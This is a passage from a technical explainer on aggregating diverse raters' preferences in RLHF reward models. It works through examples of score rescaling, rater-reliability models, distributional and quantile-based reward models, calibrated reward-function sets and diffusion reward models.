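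Developers could instead rescale everyone's scores by an explicit rule. Equal range, Peitler and Schlag's menu-based rule, assigns 0 to each rater's worst option and 1 to her best. Equal variance divides her scores by their standard deviation. The table applies both rules to A and B after adding a third option, z, which A values no more than y and B places halfway between x and y. Each cell lists the values for x, y and z.

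| Scale | Rater A | Rater B | Sum | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 1.5, 0.75 | 2, 1.5, 0.75 | x |
| Fitted rewards | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1.5, 0.75 | 1, 1.5, 0.75 | y |
| Equal range | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | x and y tie |
| Equal variance | 2.12, 0, 0 | 0, 2.45, 1.22 | 2.12, 2.45, 1.22 | y |

Each rule gives the same results whether we start from utilities or fitted rewards, so noise no longer affects the weights. The two rules differ from each other because B has an option in the middle of her range, which lowers her standard deviation and so raises her rescaled scores.

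Rescaling also removes real differences in how much people care. Someone who finds all three responses acceptable gets the same range as someone whose health depends on the choice. The weights also depend on which options are listed. If B valued z at −1.5 instead of 0.75, her preference for y over x would take up only half her range. Equal range would then give x a total of 1.5 and y a total of 1. Equal variance would also put x first, even though neither rater's values for x and y had changed.

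Developers can keep the weights stable by rescaling over a fixed set of responses. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, do something similar with simulated robots. They give each user's reward the same variance over a fixed pool of behaviours, so that one penalty for leaving the starting policy suits everyone. They use each user's percentiles in the pool to compare how well users are served, then train next for the worst-served user above a minimum level. A worst-off rule needs levels that can be compared across users, and percentiles provide them. But averaging percentiles over users would reproduce the Borda count.

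Bose and colleagues' mixtures also restrict each user's scale. Because the weights are non-negative and add up to one, a user's reward gap between two responses can't exceed the largest gap that any of the shared functions gives them. Developers can't represent a noisier user by halving all her weights, because the weights would then add up to one half.

Asking for numerical ratings, as PRISM does, wouldn't settle the matter either. *PEARL* rescales the ratings from 1–100 to 0–1, but this doesn't show that two people who both answer 80 are equally pleased.

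### Unreliable or outnumbered?

Some models estimate each rater's reliability along with the reward. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, assume that all workers judge by one shared reward r, and that worker s picks a over b with probability

σ(βₛ × (r(a) − r(b))).

Each worker's reliability βₛ lies between −1 and 1. A worker at 1 follows the shared reward, one at 0 picks at random, and one at −1 is "adversarial" because she tends to pick the worse option. The algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards and the reliabilities until both converge.

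This works well for questions with right answers. Shejole and colleagues tested it on 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older. It ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. On the difficulty of reading passages, it scored 69.6% and the ordinary fit scored 68.0%. Its advantage on the face data grew when they added artificial spammers, who made up as much as 44% of all workers.

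When raters differ in taste, the reliability model can count a minority's votes in reverse. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt answers to gentle ones by 1 unit, and 40% prefer gentle answers by 1 unit. With equal noise, adding separate reward models gives blunt answers an average lead of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The reliability model can instead reproduce everyone's choices by using the majority's utilities as the shared reward and giving the minority a reliability of −1, so that each minority vote for a gentle answer counts as evidence for blunt ones.

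The model could equally well fit the minority's utilities and label the majority adversarial, because reversing the sign of every reward and reliability leaves all the probabilities the same. The starting values or prior assumptions must determine which solution results. Shejole and colleagues' real datasets don't test this danger, since they have an independent standard of correctness.

Reliability estimates could still help with the unit problem if developers used them only to measure noise. The creators of the face dataset screened workers on pairs with large age gaps, where the answer was obvious. Developers of a reward model could similarly ask raters to compare a working answer with a broken one. Suppose A and B both value the working answer 4 units more than the broken one. A's fitted gap would be 2 because of her noise, and B's would be 4. Dividing each rater's fitted scores by that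 rater's gap makes A's lead for x +0.5 and B's −0.375, so the sum favours x, as the original utilities did.

This correction assumes that each rater is as noisy on the calibration pairs as on the rest. Developers could partly check this by using different kinds of calibration pairs. The correction also assumes that a broken answer would be equally bad for A and B, which no number of comparisons can establish.

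## What do reward models that predict a distribution add?

Developers can add up separate reward models only if they know which rater gave each label. When labels are anonymous, they can instead train one model to predict a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 and called it distributional preference learning. An ordinary reward model gives a divisive response one middling score, while a distributional model can give it a wide spread of scores. The spread is meant to show how the response's value varies with hidden context, such as who the rater is.

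### A mean and a spread

The mean-and-variance version predicts two numbers for each response, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. To predict a comparison, it treats the two responses' scores as independent draws from their distributions. The difference between two such draws is also normal, so response a beats response b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

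where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the rater picked a, the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.

The categorical version uses a fixed set of evenly spaced scores and predicts how likely each one is. Its predicted win rate for a is the probability that a's score is higher than b's, plus half the probability of a tie. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the predicted win rate. If a is equally likely to score 0 or 2 and b always scores 1, the predicted win rate is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

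Predicting a spread can correct a ranking that the pooled fit gets wrong. In an earlier example, the pooled reward model ranked option b first, although option a, which divided the raters, had the highest average utility. The mean-and-variance version can reproduce all three win rates with these values:

| Option | Average utility | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.2 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
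| b | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. The distributional model can instead widen the spread of *a*'s score, so *a* keeps the highest mean.

To measure how much of the variation in scores the text of a response explains, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

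r² = V / (V + S),

where V is the variance of the mean scores across responses and S is the average variance within a response. If V is 3 and S is 1, r² is 0.75, and they attribute the remaining quarter to hidden context.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, r² was lowest when the labels followed two standards, even though no label recorded which standard the rater had used. But a developer couldn't detect mixed standards from a single r² value, because 0.53 came from the mixture in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other.

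They then scored each response by the 1% quantile of its distribution, the level that its score falls below only 1% of the time. The table shows how often each model scored an unsafe response above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two responses was more helpful.

| Model | Training labels | Prefers unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
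| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical version with quantile scoring ranked the unsafe response above the safe one about half as often as the standard model did, but its helpfulness accuracy was 2 percentage points lower. The improvement came entirely from using the quantile. When scored by their means, both distributional models ranked the unsafe response higher more often than the standard model did.

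### Disagreement, random error and lack of data

Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread of the predicted distribution to represent hidden context rather than a shortage of data. More comparisons should remove doubt about a response's score, but they won't make raters agree. *RewardUQ* (2026) covers uncertainty from limited data, with models that predict upper and lower bounds on a response's true reward.

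Lack of data can produce a large spread without any disagreement among raters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same labels, starting from the same language model. The variance of their scores for a single response averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. That is a standard deviation of about 2, and in a Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 2 points higher than another is expected to win 88% of comparisons between them.

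A predicted spread can also mix disagreement among raters with the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. The model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) responded both to deliberately reversed labels and to inputs unlike its training data. Developers who see a wide spread on an unfamiliar topic therefore can't assume that raters disagree about it.

Even with unlimited data, the predicted spread doesn't separate differences in taste from random errors. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices don't contain enough information to tell the two apart. An even split could come from raters who pick at random or from two equal groups with opposite preferences, and repeated labels from the same rater would show which. It could also come from raters who would rather not choose, and developers can check for this by letting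 raters abstain.

### Are the means average utilities?

In the mean-and-variance model, a has a higher mean than b exactly when the model predicts that a wins most of their comparisons, because Φ exceeds ½ only when its input is positive. If the predictions match the data, the means therefore rank options by majority preference. If raters' utilities also follow the assumed normal distributions, the majority favours the option with the higher average utility, so the means rank options by average utility too.

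Pooled comparisons can't confirm this assumption. In the 70/30 example, option 1 gets the higher mean, although option 0 has the higher average utility. The categorical version can represent lopsided preferences, but it can't always tell which way they lean. Suppose raters never err, option 0 is worth 0 to everyone, and option 1 wins 70% of comparisons. These two distributions for option 1 fit equally well:

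| | 70% probability | 30% probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −10 | −2.3 |
| Second | +10 | −1 | +6.7 |

The choice between them then depends on something other than the labels, such as the network's starting values. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open under what conditions their method recovers the true distribution.

The means can also have the right order but the wrong distances between them, and Harsanyi's sum needs the right distances to rank lotteries. In the earlier example with groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, suppose the model gives a, b and c means of 26.2, 1.81 and 0 and standard deviations of 100, 1 and 1. This nearly reproduces the win rates, which are 60% for a over b, 60% for a over c and 90% for b over c. The model ranks a first, as average utility does, but it puts a over 14 times as far above c as it puts b, when the true ratio is 5. A larger standard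 deviation for a would fit the win rates even better and exaggerate the ratio further.

### Two scores from one rater

The loss treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, though the same rater gave both. Suppose a chatbot can tell a political joke, tell the same joke with a typo, or refuse. Half the raters love the joke and half find it offensive, but everyone prefers the version without the typo.

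| Response | Utility for half the raters | Utility for the other half | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 5 | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| Joke with typo | 4 | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 100 |

If raters compare only the two jokes, they agree every time. A model that predicts no spread then fits their comparisons perfectly, even though the raters' values for each joke differ by 9 units.

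If they also compare the jokes with the refusal, the results split evenly. The joke can beat its misspelled copy consistently only if both have small spreads, so the even splits require a large spread for the refusal. The fitted values in the table predict that the joke beats its copy 98.3% of the time and that the other pairs split close to 50%. Further raising the joke's mean and the refusal's standard deviation brings the predictions as close to the data as we like.

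The predicted means are in the right order, but the predicted spread is on the refusal, the one response that every rater values at 0. Ranking by the 1% quantile would therefore put the refusal last, whereas the same ranking with the true utilities would put it first. The comparisons can't show which ranking is correct, because raters would make the same choices if they instead agreed about the jokes and differed over the refusal.

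Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, criticise separate distributions because they don't record which rater holds which scores. Suppose one group values steps A and B of a task at 1 and step C at 0, while an equally large group values A and B at 0 and C at 1. Each step then has the same distribution, but doing A and B benefits only the first group, while doing B and C benefits both. A utilitarian sum needs only the averages, so it ranks the two plans equally, but a rule that accounts for fairness also needs to include which group holds which scores. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider the loss of this information harmless for chatbots, where each response stands alone, but the joke example shows that it can still result in the spread being assigned to the wrong response.

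Developers could model the correlations between scores, but they would need different data. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't determine both the means and the correlations of normally distributed utilities. For example, if all the means are equal, raters split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations. If raters instead pick the best of three responses, their choices determine both, up to a common shift and scale. But the common unit for raters' utilities comes from assuming a normal distribution, because choices alone can't provide one.

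Fang and colleagues add labels for whether a response passes a low and a high quality threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that passes the low one only 69% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. The spread of each response's scores can therefore be worked out from these labels without assuming how scores for different responses are related, provided that raters share the same thresholds. Fang and colleagues report better results than rival methods on four datasets with divided preferences. But they took the threshold labels from other reward models and AI judges, whose scores measure response quality rather than disagreement among human raters.

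### Scoring by the lowest one percent

Even if the predicted distribution is correct, ranking responses by a low quantile departs from Harsanyi's sum. In an earlier example, Ann's utilities for three responses were 10, 0 and 4, and Ben's were 0, 10 and 4. The 1% quantiles are 0, 0 and 4. Training on these scores favours the third response over a coin flip between the first two. This violates the Pareto condition, because both raters prefer the coin flip.

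Assuming a normal distribution can make quantile scoring choose a response that every rater likes less. Suppose half the raters value a response at 10, the other half value it at 1, and everyone values an alternative at 0.5. The first response's true 1% quantile is 1, but a normal distribution with the same mean (5.5) and standard deviation (4.5) has a 1% quantile of about −5, so quantile scoring would pick the alternative.

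A low quantile makes more sense when the lowest scores represent a safety standard rather than a group of people. In the HH-RLHF experiment, developers may want harmlessness to override helpfulness, no matter how helpful an unsafe response is. Using a low quantile can give harmlessness this priority without a record of which standard each rater applied.

When the predicted distribution reflects differences between raters, scoring responses by its 1st percentile gives a near-veto to any group larger than 1% of raters and ignores smaller groups, however much they stand to lose. A response can also score badly just because raters find it hard to judge, since random errors widen the spread.

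### Reward functions that match the vote

When several raters label each pair of responses, developers can use how much the raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trains mean-and-variance reward models on every rater's label, to predict which response people prefer and to flag pairs they disagree on.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate distributions with a small set of complete reward functions, whose weights add up to one. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. Because each function scores all the responses, the set can represent someone who likes both versions of the joke and someone who dislikes both.

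The paper proves that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally hard, so the paper's method builds an approximate one in stages. The first function fits the vote shares, and each later one fits the remaining error. After each stage, the method adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

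Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight functions on four datasets, using Llama-3-8B. With only two to four functions, the error on new prompts was below the minimum for any single function that always picks a definite winner. That minimum is easy to beat, because on a pair that splits 60/40, such a function has a squared error of at least 0.16, while a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an error of 0.01. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the set matches votes better than a pooled reward model.

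Adding up the functions doesn't recover a utilitarian sum, because calibration constrains only how each function orders responses. Halpern and colleagues also acknowledge that different sets of functions can match the same votes. For example, two functions that order the responses a > b > c and c > b > a perfectly match the votes of two raters who rank them b > a > c and c > a > b. If first, second and third place are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, a has the highest sum across the raters, but b has the highest sum across the functions.

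Halpern and colleagues designed the set to produce several policies, and one way to use them is to pick a policy at random for each request. Some responses then still reflect minority views, but this method can also violate the Pareto condition. If Ann and Ben both valued the third response at 6 instead of 4, each would prefer it to a coin flip between their favourites, which is worth 5 to each of them.

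### Drawing scores from a diffusion model

Other successors keep a separate distribution for each response but let it take more shapes. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) predicts a set of quantiles directly. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Diffusion Reward Models* that the predicted quantiles can cross, so that a lower quantile gets a higher score than a higher one, and that they are unstable in the tails, which quantile scoring relies on.

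Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model, as many image generators do. During training, they add random noise to the known ratings of a response, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy ratings and a language model's representation of the text. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sets of scores, which can form several clusters.

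Their main model avoids the Borda result because it learns from numerical ratings on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting raters' utilities by least squares gives average utility. Similarly, the mean of a correctly learned distribution of ratings is the average rating, but this is an average utility only if raters use the scale in the same way.

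Wang and colleagues compared the predictions with repeated human ratings of the same responses, on a scale from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the average distance between predicted and actual distributions was 0.80, against 1.03 for a baseline that gave every response the dataset's overall distribution. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on two others. It predicted separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. The clusters are therefore related to disagreement but don't reliably indicate it.

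On benchmarks that test whether a reward model picks the better response, the diffusion model averaged 66.2%. A single-score model trained on the same ratings reached 62.3%, a quantile model 64.1% and a mean-and-variance model 66.1%. The best single-score model in the comparison reached 76.9% with different training data, so predicting a distribution isn't necessary for high accuracy. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved the choice among several responses by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test.

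Wang and colleagues also trained a version on comparisons alone, which averaged 65.8%. Comparisons contain no ratings, so the researchers gave each winner an artificial score of +0.5 and each loser −0.5. A response that wins 65% of its comparisons then has an average score of 0.15. If the network learns these scores exactly and raters compare all pairs equally often, a response's mean score is its Borda count minus one half. The training loss also includes an ordinary Bradley–Terry term, which favours the same order.
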